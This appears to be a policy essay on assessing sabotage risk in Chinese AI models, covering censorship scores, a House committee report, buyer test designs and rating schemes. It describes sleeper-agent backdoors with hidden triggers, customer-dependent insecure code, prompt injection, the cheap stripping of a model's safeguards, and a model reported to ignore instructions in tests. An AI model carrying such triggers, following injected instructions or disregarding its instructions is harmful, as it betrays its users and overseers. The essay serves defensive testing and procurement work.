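Suppose an analyst thinks 1% of Chinese models carry sabotage. The law gives every company with a public chatbot a reason to train acceptable political answers, so the analyst expects 95% of models to show a political tilt, whether or not they are sabotaged. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would carry sabotage, and 95 of those would be tilted. Of the 9,900 clean models, 9,405 would be tilted. Sabotage would therefore be present in 95 of the 9,500 tilted models, or 1%, so finding a tilt in a model would not change the analyst's estimate.

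The estimate changes if the two likelihoods differ. The table keeps the 1% starting estimate.

| Tilt among sabotaged models | Tilt among clean models | Chance of sabotage in a tilted model | Chance of sabotage in an untilted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.05% | 0% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 95% | 0.6% | 7.5% |

In the second row, 95% of clean models are tilted. Tilt can then raise the estimate from 1% to at most 1.05%, even if every sabotaged model is tilted too. In the third row, many companies ignore the political rules without being punished, and the state sabotages mainly the models of companies that obey. Tilt then nearly doubles the estimate, though it stays below 2%.

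The last row assumes that saboteurs often remove the political tilt so that foreign ministries will install the model, which would make an untilted model more suspicious than a tilted one. Nobody can say which row is most accurate, because nobody has publicly identified a sabotaged Chinese model and tested it for political tilt. Until somebody does, a censorship score should not change an analyst's estimate of the risk of sabotage.

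The size of the censorship score doesn't help estimate the chance of a backdoor either. Kimi K2 Thinking scored much higher in Chinese than in English, but the same weights produced both scores, so the difference can't indicate a different chance of a backdoor.

Tilt is more informative when a buyer doesn't know where a model came from. Suppose half of unlabelled products have a Chinese base model, and a strong tilt appears in 60% of those and 5% of the others. Finding a strong tilt would raise the chance of a Chinese base from 50% to 92%. If the buyer puts the chance of sabotage at 1% for Chinese models and 0.2% for others, the estimated chance of sabotage would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%. A label stating that the base model is Chinese would have raised it to 1%.

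### Why a low score doesn't reassure

Censorship tests use political questions, but sabotage need not involve politics. In April 2025 testimony to a US House committee, the think tank IFP cited research in which Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models, which behaved normally until a set condition appeared. IFP's examples of conditions were a certain date or signs that the model was running inside an American organisation. A model like that could answer every question about Tiananmen Square frankly and still be dangerous.

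A model can also score low because other developers downloaded it and trained out much of the tilt. A buyer can't infer from that low score what else is in the weights. If an unknown account posts an "uncensored" Qwen, the buyer has to trust both Alibaba and the account.

### What the scores are good for

If the tester reports censorship scores by subject and language, they help a buyer predict where a model's answers will be unreliable. An overall score averages over the questions the tester chose, and the buyer's users will ask different ones.

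Suppose a model slants 40% of its answers about Taiwan, 10% of those about Ukraine and none about trade statistics. A test with equal numbers of questions on each topic would give it a score of 17%. A newsroom that devotes 5% of its questions to Taiwan, 25% to Ukraine and 70% to trade statistics should expect 4.5% of the answers to be slanted. A teacher who uses the model only for a course on Taiwan should expect 40%.

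The kind of error also matters, because an editor who checks every sentence of an answer can catch an invented fact but not an omission. To find an omission, the editor would need a second source or a second model.

### "Beijing's AI Playbook"

In *Beijing's AI Playbook* (20 November 2026), the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

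According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site, the committees support this finding with the research on politically sensitive prompts and insecure code. They also cite an assessment by NIST and an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Removing most of that model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

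The Zhipu evidence concerns what criminals could do with a powerful open model. It would be just as worrying if the model came from any other country, and it is no reason to think the model would harm a company that uses it for routine work such as answering emails.

The code research supports the finding better. A standard coding test doesn't mention a customer, so it can't detect a flaw that depends on who the customer is. But researchers found the apparent effect by adding a phrase to ordinary prompts, which is a reason to change the tests more than to give up on them. The committees also have a classified annex, so they may know more than they have published.

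Their three case studies are mostly about dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one might take six months.
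- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer, so spending figures would not reveal their use of Chinese models. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

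The committees make 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They want an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Without those evaluations, it would be hard to know whether the bans cover the right uses.

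### Tests for four uses

A buyer can design better tests than a general censorship benchmark, because the buyer knows what the model will do.

| Use | Main risk | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | weaker code for some customers, or actions nobody asked for | identical tasks for different customers, on an isolated network |
| Customer support | leaked data, or worse treatment of some customers | identical complaints from customers in different places |
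| News summaries and teaching | missing facts and slanted framing | articles and course questions with a checklist of facts |
| Government analysis | a distorted picture of events that officials act on | past events with well-established facts, in the languages of the source documents |

Each test should use the version the buyer will deploy, with its fine-tuning, standing instructions and search tools. Albergotti describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it said evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A buyer who tested only the DeepSeek model would have wrongly expected the distilled model to give the same answer.

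For a coding agent, the tester could give the model the same task twice, once for the real customer and once for an invented company in the same industry, then try to break into both programs. If 20% of the invented company's programs have severe flaws and 25% of the customer's do, the tester needs about 1,100 programs for each company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. CrowdStrike had at most 250 for each phrase it added to its prompts. A censorship score can't replace this test, because Booz Allen found no weakness for US government customers in Kimi K2.5, even though it is one of the most ideologically tilted models.

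Coding agents can also do damage while writing good code. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests. The tester should therefore record every file the agent opens and every connection it attempts. Running the agent on an isolated network keeps a bad action from doing harm, whatever its cause.

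Customer-support models rarely need to discuss Beijing's policies, but they handle names, addresses and payments. A company like Airbnb could send its model the same refund dispute from a host in Taipei and a host in Osaka, in Mandarin, Japanese and English, and compare the refunds. It should also hide instructions in some messages, such as a request to reveal another guest's address, to see whether the model follows them. These attacks, known as prompt injection, work on models from any country, but *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, describes Chinese models as especially susceptible. At 80,000 exchanges a day, a fault that affects one exchange in 10,000 would occur about eight times a day.

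A news summariser needs a test of what it leaves out. An editor could take 100 articles about protests, half in China and half elsewhere, and list five essential facts for each. If the summaries keep 90% of the facts about protests in Serbia and 70% of those about Hong Kong, readers are getting a slanted account even if every sentence is true. A history teacher could do the same with questions from the course. People should grade at least a sample of the answers, because the AI graders that Yang and colleagues checked missed more than half of the slanted answers.

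Government analysts need to test models on more than questions about China, because DeepSeek also inserted Beijing's position into answers about Ukraine. An experienced analyst would delete such additions. A summary of 300 Russian documents that leaves out the most incriminating one is more dangerous, because an analyst who hasn't read the documents wouldn't notice the omission. A foreign ministry should therefore test the model on collections its staff have already read.

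A ministry is also one of the few users for whom a narrow backdoor is a serious possibility. No practical test can rule one out, so the ministry should limit what the model can access and do. If the model can read documents but can't send anything out or change files, a hidden trigger can do less damage, though it could still distort a summary.

All these tests need a comparison with models from other countries. American models have absorbed Chinese state media too, and their developers often test their own models. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a score of 94% for Claude on its own test of political even-handedness. If an American model keeps only 72% of the facts about Hong Kong, switching to it from a Chinese model that keeps 70% would achieve little.

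### The US instruction to test Chinese models

The US government took a narrower approach in July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The plan also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, put the purchasing rule into effect the same day, as CSET explains.

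The administration is therefore concerned about political bias in models from both countries, but its order to measure party talking points applies only to Chinese ones. This is partly reasonable, since American developers have no legal duty to uphold an official ideology. But a talking-points score for a Chinese model is hard to interpret without one for an American model on the same questions. CAISI recognised this in 2025, when it included American models in its comparisons.

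CAISI then stopped publishing political results. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, complained that the agency's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future models for them. The agency had lost two leaders since April, one after four days in the job.

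Even specialists can overstate the trend when they lack new results. In Chinese, CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking about the same as an older DeepSeek model, yet the Just Security article claims that CAISI has found party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages.

Limited funding is part of the problem. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST $10 million to evaluate the abilities and weaknesses of China's leading models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026). The Just Security article estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would cost $60 million a year, including regular tests of Chinese models. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would authorise $300 million over three years.

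### The Chinese reply

Chinese commentators see such testing as part of a campaign to scare customers away. Gao and Huang (2026) interviewed Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his team for *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Wang's team argues that a ban would be hard to enforce and would anger American companies that save money with Chinese models. The team says Washington therefore wants a "chilling effect", in which companies avoid the models without being told to. According to the team, a typical tactic is to have think tanks, universities and security firms run "security tests" and publish "risk reports".

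As some American evidence for this, the article quotes a July Axios report in which a source described a push to highlight potential backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who wrote that agencies should issue guidance that creates "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Many companies that publish alarming results also sell a remedy.

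These motives are a good reason to check the results, but they don't make the results wrong. Qwen's answers about Taiwan are the same whoever asks the questions, and anyone can download the weights and repeat a test whose prompts are public. Chinese universities could run the same tests on Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS and publish what they find. The complaint is strongest against tests run by someone with a product to sell, using secret prompts and no American models for comparison, and weakest against tests like Pan and Xu's.

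### One rating or three?

A regulator could give each model a single rating based on its country of origin, or rate its political bias, code security and hidden behaviour separately.

The best argument for considering a model's origin is that testing is weak. If nobody can reliably find a backdoor, a buyer has to ask who could have ordered one and whether the developer could have refused. The US Commerce Department used this reasoning in 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, however well the software worked. A January 2025 rule on connected cars applied similar reasoning to a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology. Origin is also easy to check when developers disclose it, and a company can't improve its rating by training a model to pass a test.

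Dependence is another argument for an origin rating. Remler thinks wide adoption gives the party leverage, which no test of a model's answers or code could measure.

But a rating based on origin would treat very different products alike. Chinese models differed widely in Booz Allen's code tests, and an invoice sorter with no internet access would get the same rating as an agent that controls a power station. The rating is also hard to assign once a model has been adapted, as with Composer 2, an American product built on a Chinese model. The committees' bill of materials would help with that under any rating system.

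Separate ratings are useful because each problem has its own remedy. A newspaper can avoid a tilted model for foreign news, a software company can scan code for flaws, and a power company can restrict what an agent can access. Averaging the ratings would hide these differences. A model that scores 9 out of 10 for tilt and 1 for insecure code has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but the first is a much better choice for a programmer. Developers would also have a reason to fix a specific fault if doing so improved their rating. NIST took a similar approach when it announced its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, treating security shortcomings and censorship as distinct problems.

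The rating for hidden behaviour is the weak point. For most models, an accurate entry would be "no backdoor found, and the tests could easily have missed one", which busy buyers may read as a pass. A regulator could avoid this by basing the rating mainly on the developer's legal exposure, the history of the particular model file and the access the buyer plans to give the model, and giving less weight to test results.

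The assessment would then consider a model's origin where it is most informative, and judge tilt and code security using the same measurements for American, Chinese and European models. This would justify keeping Chinese models out of a few systems where a single hidden failure could be catastrophic, such as power grid controls. It would not justify excluding a Chinese model from sorting invoices, even if that model refuses every question about Tiananmen Square.
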